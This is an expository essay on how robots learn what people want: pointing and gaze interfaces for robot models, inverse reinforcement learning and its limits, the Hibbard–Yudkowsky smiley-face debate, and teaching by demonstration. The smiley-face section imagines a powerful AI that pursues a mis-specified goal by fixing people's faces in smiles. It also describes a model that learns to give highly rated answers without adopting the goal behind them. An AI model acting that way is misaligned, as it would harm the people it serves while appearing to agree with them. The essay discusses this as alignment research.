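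Finally, the robot model has to receive the result, often as a mark drawn on its camera image. A designer can skip most of these steps by letting the user mark the image directly, though the user then needs a screen. *DeicticVLA* (2026) uses clicks on a screen that shows the robot's view, because clicks vary less between users than sketches do and existing software can turn a click into an outline of the object.

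### A box, a ray and a glance

*Point What You Mean* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents Point-VLA, which lets a user point to a target by drawing a box around it on a picture the overhead camera took at the start of the task. The user adds a short instruction, such as "pick up". The user can also point by hand, and a vision-language model (a network that takes in images and text and answers in text) then draws the box. The paper gives no separate success rate for hand gestures, so its results are mainly evidence about boxes.

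The researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, and tested it on a two-armed robot. The six tasks included picking one of eight identical bottles, taking an egg from a particular slot in a tray, and putting a cup on a particular spot on a bare table. The robot succeeded 92.5% of the time with a box and 32.4% with a detailed written instruction. Yu and colleagues summarise the difference as 95% against 25% for the tasks that words can fully describe.

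Even a box around an egg is ambiguous, because it could mean "this egg" or "this part of the picture", and both fit as long as the tray stays still. To favour the first reading, the researchers randomly shifted the marked pictures during training. When the tray moved by up to 10 cm during a test, the robot still took the right egg 80% of the time, compared with 20% for a version trained without the shifts.

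*GIVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses real hand gestures. Its software finds the joints of the index finger, extends the finger into a ray, and draws the ray and the hand's skeleton on the robot's camera image. A vision-language model then describes the gesture and what the robot should do, such as pick up the target and wait. The description leaves out the object's name, so the robot has to identify the target from the ray.

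They tested this on a Galaxea R1-Lite, a wheeled robot with two arms. A person pointed at a peach, a mango or a carrot, and the robot had to pick it up, wait for the person to hold out an open palm, and deliver it. The robot reached for the right object in 26 of 30 trials, compared with 14 for π0.5 without the additions and about 10 expected by chance. It completed the handover in 24 trials, compared with none for π0.5 alone. The handover comparison overstates the value of pointing, because π0.5 alone grasped only two objects.

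With only the skeleton and the ray, the robot identified the right object 70% of the time but completed just 20% of handovers. Adding the text raised correct identification to 87% and completed handovers to 80%.

In Gaze2Act, the person wears eye-tracking glasses and says a keyword while looking at the target. The system outlines that object in the robot's view and tracks it until the next keyword. Zuo and colleagues tested it on a Unitree G1 humanoid, with 50 trials per task. On ten tasks that involved choosing between similar objects, it succeeded 89.0% of the time. Given only words, the same base model succeeded 24.2% of the time, and two systems that outlined the target based on words reached 44.6% and 46.4%.

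The advantage of gaze depended on how easy the objects were to describe. With patterned cups, one of the two systems that used words to outline the target did as well as gaze (94% compared with 92%). With bread, neither did better than 32%, while gaze reached 96%.

### Did words fail, or did the robot?

A written instruction can fail because words can't identify the target or because the robot model is bad at acting on words, so these results may be weaker evidence for showing over telling than they seem. Two tests by Yu and colleagues help separate these causes. In one, they gave their text descriptions to general vision-language models and asked the models only to locate the target. In the other, they gave the robot the box's corner coordinates as text.

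| Target | Robot, given words | Vision-language models, locating the target from words | Robot, given coordinates as text | Robot, given a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bottle of eight | 43% | about 70% | 83% | 94% |
| One egg in a tray | 10% | about 60% | 70% | 87% |

The box beat words by 51 percentage points for the bottle and 77 for the egg. If the robot could locate objects from text as well as the vision-language models did, those gaps would shrink by about 27 and 50 points. So at least half of each gap seems to come from how the robot model links words to movement, which is also how the researchers interpret it. The comparison is rough, because locating an object is easier than picking it up and the vision-language models are different networks from the robot's. With boxes, however, the robot seldom failed to pick something up once it had the right target.

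The rest of the gap may not be due to language either. "Row 2, column 3" identifies exactly one egg, and a person could follow that instruction nearly every time.

The results with coordinates support the same conclusion. Coordinates are also text, and they recovered most of the benefit of the box, although an owner would never speak in them. They worked much less well than the box when the tray moved (37% compared with 80%), so the form of the information matters as well as its content.

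Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, offer further evidence that better training can close some of the gap. They trained a VLA to direct its internal attention to the parts of the image where a program predicted a person would look. At test time the model received only the usual images and instructions, with no gaze information. Its success rate on simulated tasks about spatial relations rose from 85.9% to 95.5%.

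The bare tabletop is the strongest evidence of a real limit of language. A spot with no landmarks nearby is hard to describe, and even the strongest vision-language models could not find it. The robot succeeded 30% of the time with words and 95% of the time when a box marked the spot. An owner who wants a vase moved to an exact spot on an empty sideboard does better to point. For most other targets, I expect the advantage of pointing to shrink as robot models get better at following text.

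### How people and robots misread a point

A person pointing from across the room makes almost the same gesture for either of two glasses side by side. Liu and colleagues found that their robot sometimes chose the wrong object, or missed its grasp, when the hand was unusually far from the table. They compute the pointing ray by extending the finger by a fixed factor, without depth information, so the ray can end between two objects.

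People also misread each other's pointing. According to *Perspective determines the production and interpretation of pointing gestures*, people point by lining up a finger with the target as they see it. Observers see the arm from outside and roughly extend the line from the shoulder through the finger, so they judge the target to be higher than it is. *Perception of pointing gestures in 3D space* describes another bias in people who saw a pointer from the side on a screen. Their estimates drifted towards the height of the pointer's shoulder instead of following a straight line from the arm.

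A robot that uses the shoulder line makes the same mistake as the observer. The shoulder is lower than the eye, so a line from it through the same hand is flatter and meets the table further away. This may be why Sassali and Pieters found that their system overshot, most of all for distant targets. The eye-to-wrist line did worst in the test by He and colleagues, who used the wrist because software detects it more reliably than a finger. That result seems to count against starting the line at the eye, but people line up a finger with the target, not a wrist.

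A designer could leave the whole task to a vision-language model, but these models still interpret gestures less accurately than people do. For *Beyond Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected over 15,000 images of a hand pointing at something, seen from the pointer's viewpoint. Given the real photographs and a vague phrase such as "this object", the best existing model drew a sufficiently accurate box around the target 70% of the time. A method that made the model reason step by step about the finger's direction reached 82%, and people reached 92%.

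The hand helped the models surprisingly little. Given only the image, which showed the hand, one of the best models drew an accurate box 57% of the time. Adding the hand's coordinates raised this to 61%, while adding the phrase instead raised it to 68%. People did about equally well with either the hand or the phrase.

Gaze is ambiguous for a different reason. People look at things all the time without meaning anything by it, as when the owner glances at the candle to check that it is out. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that gaze can drift or explore, and that their system assumes the person is looking at the object she wants. The keyword reduces this risk by serving as an ostensive cue, since only a glance that comes with it counts. However, the owner has to keep her eyes on the plate as she speaks, and many people would naturally look at the robot.

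The difference in viewpoint matters most when the person changes their mind. Zuo and colleagues had a person choose another cup while the robot was reaching for the first. The system had to match the new cup across two very different views, distinguish it from similar cups nearby, and redirect the moving arm. It succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, while the two systems that relied on words succeeded in 4 and 5.

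### Combining a gesture with words, or asking

Since pointing and language fail in different ways, a robot can use each to narrow down the other. Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026), in *MIGU*, do this with probabilities. A vision-language model lists the objects that the words might refer to and gives each object $h$ a confidence score $c_h$. A geometric model calculates $p(g \mid x)$, which is how likely the observed pointing direction $g$ would be if the person meant the point $x$. The robot's belief that the person means object $h$ is then

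$$b(h) \propto c_h \,\max_{x \in h}\, p(g \mid x)$$

An object scores highly only if it fits the words and at least one point on it fits the gesture. The geometric model allows for human error as well as errors in detecting the hand. Studies of vision have found that people misjudge direction by about 2.5° and distance by about 4%, and the model calculates how far those errors would turn the finger.

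The robot then decides whether to act or to ask one yes-or-no question. If $R$ is the reward for getting the right object and $h^*$ is the most likely one, acting immediately is worth

$$V_{\text{act}} = b(h^*)\,R$$

Asking costs $C$, for the delay and the bother, but leaves the robot with an updated belief $b_y$ after each possible answer $y$:

$$V_{\text{ask}} = -C + \sum_{y} p(y)\,\max_h b_y(h)\,R$$

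In one trial, a person asked for a bottle and pointed towards several. The two leading candidates had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. The method keeps only the most likely candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, so these two remained, and rescaling gave them about 0.57 and 0.43. Acting immediately was therefore worth $0.57R$, where $R$ is the reward. A question that separates the two bottles, such as one about their colour or position, would make the robot certain, so asking was worth $R - C$, where $C$ is the penalty for asking. The robot should ask whenever $C$ is less than 43% of $R$. It asked, then planned a grasp for the right bottle.

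Lu and colleagues report that the system identified the right target 83% of the time on 100 real scenes, compared with 51% from pointing alone and 46% from language alone. In 24 trials on a wheeled humanoid, the robot produced a successful plan 20 times without questions and 22 with them. Two extra successes are too few to show how much asking helps, but the rule is sensible and adds no work for the owner when the target is clear.

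The method can fail when the model makes a confident but wrong guess about what the words mean. In another trial, a person pointed to where a cup should go. The gesture could also have meant the floor or an area near the bin, but the vision-language model favored tables, which was correct. The same preference would count against the right location if the owner wanted the cup on the floor, perhaps to catch a drip. An assumption about what people usually want is least reliable when someone wants something unusual, which is also when they are most likely to point.

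He and colleagues measured how much bad cues hurt a robot's performance. In their simulation, a robot searched a grid for an object and combined gesture, language and vision by multiplying their likelihoods. It found the object 89% of the time with both human cues, 71% with language alone, 62% with gesture alone and 48% with neither. Success fell to 17% with a wrong gesture, 9% with wrong language and 2% with conflicting cues, all far below the 48% the robot achieved without human cues. Multiplying likelihoods works well when each cue is noisy but not misleading, but a designer also has to allow for cues that are wrong. MIGU's rule gives only partial protection, because it triggers a question only if the combined scores leave real doubt.

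### Which object, but seldom why

In all these systems, the gesture or glance mainly selects a target. Words such as "pick up" specify the action, and the robot learns how to perform it from recorded demonstrations. Human pointing also requires the observer to relate the gesture to the situation, according to *An Interactive View on the Development of Deictic Pointing in Infancy*.

Gaze2Act goes a little further by using gaze to select the action. Looking at one part of a cup made the robot hand the cup over, and looking at another part made it pour. But the robot learned these pairings from its training demonstrations, so an owner who didn't know them could not use them.

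Suppose the owner points at the vase and says "leave that". A robot that reads the gesture perfectly has the right object and action for this evening, but not her reason. If she is worried that the vase will break in the dishwasher, the robot should leave the crystal glasses too. If she just likes flowers on the table, the glasses can go in, and so can the vase once the flowers have died.

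## Why one demonstration fits many goals

A robot has to work out why its owner wants the vase left on the table before it can know what else to leave there. Researchers usually treat this as a problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

The learner watches someone act and infers the reward function behind the behaviour. This is more work than copying the behaviour, but Ramachandran and Amir argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that it is worthwhile when the surroundings change, because the learner can compute a new policy from the same reward function.

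### From a choice to a goal

To infer a goal from a choice, the learner needs a model of how goals lead to choices. The usual one assumes that people mostly do what serves their goals best, and that they slip less often when a slip would cost them more:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action the person took, and $R$ is a candidate reward function. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward under $R$ that she can expect if she takes $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The sum runs over every action $a'$ she could have taken, so that the probabilities add up to 1. $\lambda$ measures how noisy her choices are. If it is close to zero, she almost always picks the best action, and if it is very large, she picks almost at random. Ramachandran and Amir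 write $\alpha$ for $1/\lambda$ and treat it as the learner's confidence in the demonstrator.

Bayes' rule then turns observed choices into beliefs about goals:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

$D$ is the $n$ pairs of situations $s_i$ and actions $a_i$ that the learner observed. $P(R)$, the prior, is how likely the learner thought $R$ was before watching, and $P(R \mid D)$, the posterior, is how likely it is afterwards. The sign $\propto$ means the learner still has to rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Ramachandran and Amir multiply the probabilities because they assume the person follows one fixed policy. They also assume she is trying to earn reward, rather than experimenting to see what happens.

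The result is a probability distribution over many goals. A robot often has to act before it knows which goal is right. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the robot then does best, on average, by following the policy that is optimal for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

For example, suppose a table holds a red cup on the left and a blue plate on the right, and a person picks up the cup. The robot considers three goals equally likely: she wants something red, she wants a cup, or she wants whatever is on the left. Each goal gives a reward of 1 for an object that fits it and 0 for one that doesn't. The task ends when she picks something up, so $Q$ is simply this reward. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each goal gives her choice a probability of

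$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} \approx 0.88$$

The three goals explain the choice equally well, so each keeps its probability of one third. A second demonstration can separate them, but only if the person chooses from the right table:

| Second table | She takes | "Red" | "Cup" | "Left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as before | Red cup | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Red cup on the right, blue plate on the left | Red cup | 47% | 47% | 6% |
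| Red plate and blue cup on the right, blue plate on the left | Blue cup | 11% | 79% | 11% |

The last table works best because each object on it fits exactly one goal. Her choice has a probability of $7.39/9.39 \approx 0.79$ if she wants a cup, and $1/9.39 \approx 0.11$ if she wants something red or something on the left. If she makes the same choice at another table like it, the probability that she wants a cup rises to 0.96. A teacher who understood this would set out such a table on purpose.

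The calculation compares only the goals on the robot's list. Suppose the cup was also the object nearest to her hand both times. If the robot had started with "nearest" as a fourth candidate, it would now give "cup" and "nearest" a probability of 44% each. If it had never considered "nearest", it would give "cup" 79% on the same evidence, which is far too confident.

Words can narrow down the possible goals faster. "Bring me a cup" rules out "red", "left" and "nearest" as explanations at once, provided the robot already knows what a cup is. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines words with demonstrations for a robot arm that hands a person a mug of coffee. A curved path past a laptop could mean the person wants the mug kept away from the laptop, wants it close to herself, or just likes curves. The system gives a language model the instruction and a description of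 the scene, and the model picks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter. Training then penalises the reward function for responding to the others.

The demonstration can also clarify the words. The instruction "Stay away" leaves out what to avoid, but the language model can compare the demonstrated path with the shortest one and infer that the person meant the laptop. Hwang and colleagues report up to 15% better performance than earlier methods that combined IRL with language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

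### What no amount of watching can settle

Some reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so no demonstration can tell them apart. The simplest example is a function that gives zero reward for everything. Every policy is optimal for this function, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, so it fits any demonstration.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal, assuming the demonstrator makes no mistakes. To choose from this set, the paper suggests taking the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the all-zero function, but the person's real goal may not be the one with the widest margin. The noisy-choice model also rules out the all-zero function, since a person who cared about nothing would choose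 at random.

Other rivals survive even the noisy-choice model. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each situation $s$, and define a new reward function

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows the action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. This change is known as potential shaping. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $\Phi$ is 5 whenever the person is holding a plate and 0 otherwise. Picking up a plate now earns her an extra 4.5 points, and putting it down costs her 5. But the cost comes a step later, so it counts as $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and the two cancel out. If she holds the plate for longer, she loses half a point per step, and the discounted total is still zero. $R'$ looks like the reward function of someone who loves picking up plates, yet it produces the same behaviour as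 $R$.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains when the learner has unlimited data and a correct model of how the demonstrator chooses. A demonstrator who never errs reveals only which actions are best, but one who errs as the noisy-choice formula describes also reveals how much worse each mistake is, through how often it occurs. Even then, the learner can't rule out potential shaping or shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar limit that holds no matter how rich the data are.

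Most of this ambiguity is harmless while the robot stays in the same kitchen, because all the remaining reward functions have the same best policy there. But their best policies can differ elsewhere.

Suppose an owner has an old dishwasher that chips one glass in ten. She values a clean glass at 1 and a chipped one at −1, so using the machine is worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ per glass. Washing by hand is worth only 0.6 to her because it takes time, so she uses the machine. A rival reward function that gives 0.5 for a clean glass and 3.5 for a chipped one also makes the machine worth $0.45 + 0.35 = 0.8$, so nothing she does in this kitchen can show which function is hers. Suppose a robot that has watched her then moves to a kitchen where the machine chips half the glasses. The machine is worth 0 there under the owner's real values, so the robot should wash by hand. If the robot had learned the rival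 function instead, it would value the machine at 2 and load every glass.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the learned reward function can be almost arbitrarily wrong wherever actions have different effects from those in training. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that even a small difference in those effects, or in the discount factor, removes any guarantee against such errors. These are worst cases, and a sensible prior would give very little weight to the possibility that a person likes chipped glasses. But then only the prior protects the glasses, because the demonstrations fit both reward functions.

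A written rule mostly avoids this problem. "Chipped glasses are bad" means the same thing in both kitchens, but the owner has to think of chipping to write it.

Showing can escape it too, if the demonstrations come from more than one kitchen. An owner who washes by hand when the machine is rough on glasses has refuted the rival. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analysed this for noisy demonstrators, and Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, built a teaching method around it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as clean glasses and minutes spent. A sign that the teacher prefers one course of action, $\xi^+$, to another, $\xi^-$, then gives an inequality:

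$$w \cdot \big(f(\xi^+) - f(\xi^-)\big) \ge 0$$

$w$ is the list of weights the learner is trying to find, and $f(\xi)$ adds up the features along a course of action, discounting later ones. Each inequality rules out all the weights on one side of a boundary. Some boundaries can't be revealed by any amount of feedback in a given environment, so the method first selects environments that complement each other and then selects feedback within them. A learner taught this way did better in new environments than a learner whose teacher spread the same amount of feedback evenly.

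Larian and colleagues also found that with only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the weights more than other kinds of feedback did, because each demonstration implies that the teacher preferred what she did to many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, asking the teacher to compare pairs of behaviours narrowed down the weights more than demonstrations did.

### Telling wants from mistakes

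These results all assume that the learner knows how the person's goals lead to her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ is what she wants, and the planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and forgetfulness. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

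Their first theorem is that every possible reward function is compatible with what the learner sees, even if it knows $\pi$ perfectly. The proof is one line: for any $R$, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. If a robot makes no assumptions about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss, compared with the best policy, at least half as large as the worst loss possible.

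Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. In another, at each moment she wants only to do exactly what she is doing. Every sensible pair also has an opposite, $(-p, -R)$, in which she wants the reverse of everything and reliably fails to get it, and the program for this opposite is hardly any longer.

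In the cup example, suppose the robot considers the goal "avoid cups", which gives −1 for a cup and 0 for anything else, and sets $\lambda$ to −0.5, which describes someone who tends to do whatever is worst for her. For the cup, $\exp(Q/\lambda) = \exp(-1/{-0.5}) = e^2$, the same value as for a person who wants a cup. The two accounts give the same probabilities at every table, so the robot cannot tell them apart by watching her at more tables.

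The noisy-choice formula avoids this only because its users assume that $\lambda$ is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. Such assumptions specify which wants are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot establish them.

The theorem is beyond dispute, but the argument about simplicity is less secure because it depends on which programming languages count as reasonable. It also relies on the conjecture that any sensible account of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture by describing how many biases people have and how differently cultures explain the same behaviour. They don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what somebody wants and when she has slipped up, so they must share some normative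 assumptions, and a designer could try to build these into a machine.

Skalse and Abate show how accurate the assumptions have to be for the noisy-choice model. If the robot only needs to find the best policy for the same surroundings, the model works for any demonstrator who takes the best action more often than any other in each situation. If the robot needs to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, the model can have the wrong value of $\lambda$ but no other error.

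An owner who occasionally leaves a plate on the table does little harm to what the robot learns. But if she forgets the salad bowl every night because it stands behind the flowers, the robot will learn to leave it there.

She could tell the robot that she keeps forgetting the bowl. That helps, but speaking is behaviour too, so the robot still has to assume something about how her words relate to her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions. It is reasonable to assume that people mostly mean what they say, but this is still a normative assumption.

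### Teaching a machine what happiness is

An owner can easily check whether her robot has understood "cup". It is harder to check whether it has understood a value such as happiness, and people have argued for more than two decades about whether a machine could learn such values from examples.

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that the intelligent machines would be rewarded when people were happy. The plan combined teaching by example with reward, because labelled examples would define what the machines were rewarded for.

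Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that a superintelligent machine of this kind might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that such a machine would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by pictures of them. He considered the example a failure of intelligence rather than of values. By then he had also changed his proposal so that the machine would keep learning to recognise people and their emotions.

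In his email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) and again in *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard was confusing two abilities. Any machine can tell a smiling person from a molecular smiley face, because the images differ. But whether both count as smiles depends on what the teacher had in mind, which the images don't show. Someone sorting paintings might well want the Mona Lisa's painted smile to count.

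Yudkowsky imagines a machine that learns from three smiles, labelled as positive examples, and a mixture of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled as negative. Later it encounters molecular smiley faces. One rule classes them as smiles and another does not, yet both fit every training example. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of examples still leaves a vast number of rules that fit, so the choice among them depends on which rules the learner favours to begin with.

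He doesn't think written definitions avoid this problem. People underestimate how complex their own concepts are because they never have to think about most of the borderline cases, and someone writing a definition will overlook the same cases as someone picking examples.

Critics have since replied that modern models generalise such concepts much as people do. The counting argument applies equally to "cat", which neural networks learn well, so it can't show that learning will fail. Yudkowsky also mocked the idea by asking why nobody simply trained a neural network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves. Networks trained on moves or positions now play chess very well. If somebody asks a current language model whether it would be good to fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, it answers no.

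One likely reason is that a language model has already learned a great deal about people, faces and moods from human writing before it sees the three photographs. To a learner with those concepts, "the expression of a happy person" is a simple idea. Wittgenstein remarked that the same pointing has different results after different training, and here the model's earlier training helps it understand what is being pointed at. The molecular smiley face now looks mistaken as an argument that machines could not learn what people mean by a smile.

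But a machine can learn a concept without adopting it as a goal. Suppose developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. People will rate "no" highly as an answer to the question about smiley faces, so the model will learn to say "no" whether or not its policy serves anyone's happiness. We can infer from the answer that the model has the concept, but we learn little about what the model would do if it controlled a galaxy.

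A concept also has to be more accurate when a machine pursues it as a goal than when the machine only answers questions about it. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts one option in a million. Someone who checks a hundred examples will almost certainly find no mistakes, but a machine that searches a billion options for the highest score will come across about a thousand of them, and some may score higher than anything the teacher wanted.

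A machine can learn a concept perfectly and still have the wrong goal, because its teacher pointed at the wrong concept. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that has learned exactly which human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can only produce smiles by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix their faces in a smile.

Writing the goal down solves neither of these problems. A policy can fail to pursue a written goal as easily as one given through examples, and a person who writes "make people smile" makes the same mistake as one who points at smiles.

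### Cases unlike the examples

Even a learner with the right concept and the right goal will eventually meet cases that its examples do not settle. Suppose the learner that has seen only small black dogs next meets wolves and Saint Bernards. It might extend "dog" to the wolves, or exclude the Saint Bernards because they are so big. When it later meets the rest of the animal kingdom, it will build on that decision, and may end up with a concept that covers dogs and wolves, or only small dogs. If it had met all the animals at once, it would probably have arrived at the usual concept. The learner's final concept can therefore depend on the order in which it meets new cases, which the teacher may not control.

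With dogs, the teacher can correct the learner because she knows the answer, but with moral concepts she may not. Yudkowsky gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. Someone in ancient Greece could have shown a learner any number of living and dead people without giving it a way to decide her case. Nobody there had needed to think about life support, so it didn't influence how they sorted the examples.

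A written definition would have done no better. Plato is said to have defined a human as a featherless biped, then added "with broad flat nails" when Diogenes produced a plucked chicken. He changed the definition rather than count the chicken as human because he already had a concept of a human, learned from examples. One advantage of definitions over examples is that they can cover something nobody has ever seen, as long as somebody has imagined it.

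In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI is likely to have options that nobody could have imagined. Human teachers can't give examples of these options, because they would have to think of them first. Conitzer can't give one either, so he uses an analogy in which ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests.

In one story, humans have learned which actions to take for ants, much as an AI system learns from demonstrations. They build bridges and kill anteaters. When a fungus starts to wipe out the colonies, they identify it but do nothing, because no ant could have shown them how to use an antifungal. Rewards cause a different problem, in which humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters set up anteater farms so they always have more to kill.

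Written rules also fail the ants. In another story, the Ant Hill is a sacred concept that the humans may not modify. They colonise the galaxy to protect it, but they can't offer the ants a home on another planet, which the ants might have liked, because that would mean changing the hill. Instructions are made of concepts, and the ants' concepts are a poor fit for options like moving to another planet.

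How much this matters depends on how far AI is beyond people. Conitzer writes about AI that is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, and he accepts that many alignment researchers have something more modest in mind. If people could understand an AI's options with enough help, they could judge them one at a time, even if they could never have thought of them in advance. For example, a household robot that finds a strange new way to clean a vase can describe it to the owner and ask whether to use it.

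## Demonstrations made to teach, and learners that misjudge them

An owner who knows her robot is learning from her can choose actions that rule out the wrong goals. For example, with the red cup and the blue plate, she could lay out a second table on which each object fits only one goal. Psychologists distinguish showing, or acting so that an observer learns the goal, from doing, or acting only to reach it.

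When people tie a shoe to teach a child how, they move slowly, exaggerate their movements, and pause at the important steps and repeat them, as Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe in *Communication in Action* (2020). Parents move similarly when they show an infant a new object. These changes show an observer which parts of the action are essential. But standard algorithms for learning from demonstration treat exaggerated demonstrations as sub-optimal, according to *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022).

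A teacher can show her goal clearly without exaggerating. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) describes a table with a green and a red block close together and a blue block further away. The teacher wants the blue block next to the green one. If she moves the blue block, it ends up near the red one too, and the learner can't tell which of the two mattered. If she moves the green block to the blue one instead, the red block stays behind and the goal is clear.

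### Choosing examples for a learner

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, propose a rule for how a helpful teacher picks examples. If $h$ is the idea she wants to teach and $d$ is an example she could give, the probability that she gives it is

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

Here $P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)$ is how strongly the learner would believe $h$ after seeing $d$, and $\alpha$ measures how consistently the teacher picks the most effective example. If $\alpha$ is 0, she picks at random from the true examples. If $\alpha$ is 1, her chance of picking an example is proportional to how strongly the learner would believe the right answer after seeing it. If $\alpha$ is very large, she almost always picks the best example.

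Suppose the owner wants to teach "cup" and has already taken the red cup once. The three possible second tables from the earlier example would leave the robot 33%, 47% and 79% sure of "cup". With $\alpha = 1$, she would choose them 21%, 29% and 50% of the time. With $\alpha = 5$, she would choose the best table 92% of the time. Shafto and colleagues let the teacher's choices vary because she cannot know exactly what the learner already believes, so the example she thinks is best may not be the best one for the learner.

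A learner who knows that a helpful teacher chose the example can draw a stronger conclusion from it. With $P(h)$ as the learner's prior belief,

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Each rule contains the other because the teacher and learner reason about each other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks true examples at random, work out what a learner would conclude, work out which examples a teacher would choose for that learner, and repeat until nothing changes. The rules can have several solutions, and the starting point determines which one this method reaches.

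Shafto and colleagues tested the rules with a game in which a teacher shows a learner where a hidden rectangle is by marking points inside or outside it. Two points marked inside the rectangle are consistent with every rectangle that contains them both. But a learner who expects the teacher to mark opposite corners can draw the smallest rectangle that contains both points, and a teacher who expects the learner to do this will mark the corners.

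Eighteen students played the teacher and gave two examples per rectangle. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they placed inside the rectangle were in the corners, and 97% of those they placed outside were in the band nearest its edge. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners, but students who had picked the points themselves, without knowing where the rectangle was, did not. The second group was right, because two arbitrary points inside a rectangle are seldom at its corners, and the smallest rectangle around them would usually be too small.

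### What people do when they show

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, applied the teaching rule to demonstrations. The example becomes a path $j$ that the demonstrator takes, and the idea becomes the reward function $R$ behind it:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

The observer in this formula assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, and infers her goal with the noisy-choice formula. The reasoning stops there and is not repeated in rounds, as it is in the rectangle game.

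In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a small grid with three possible goal squares. The researchers told one group where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They told the other group to show a partner where it was, and said their bonus would depend on how well the partner did. Several routes led to each goal. To reach one goal, for example, a person could go up and then right, or right and then up, but going right first also looked like the start of a trip to the goal in the lower right corner.

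For two of the goals, each of which came up three times, the model predicts which route a teacher will prefer. People who were showing took the disambiguating path an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing. They did this even though arriving at a goal was enough to reveal it. They also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model does not predict. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people wanted to make clear that they were heading straight for it.

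In the second experiment, demonstrations could teach a learner something useful on other grids. Fifty-eight people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. All fifty-eight knew which colours were safe. Half earned only the points they scored themselves, while the other half also earned whatever a second person would score on a different grid after watching them.

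People doing the task took short routes to the goal. Those showing it visited the different safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colours. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those doing the task. Once they had stepped on a coloured tile, 87% of their later steps were on coloured tiles, compared with 82% for those doing the task.

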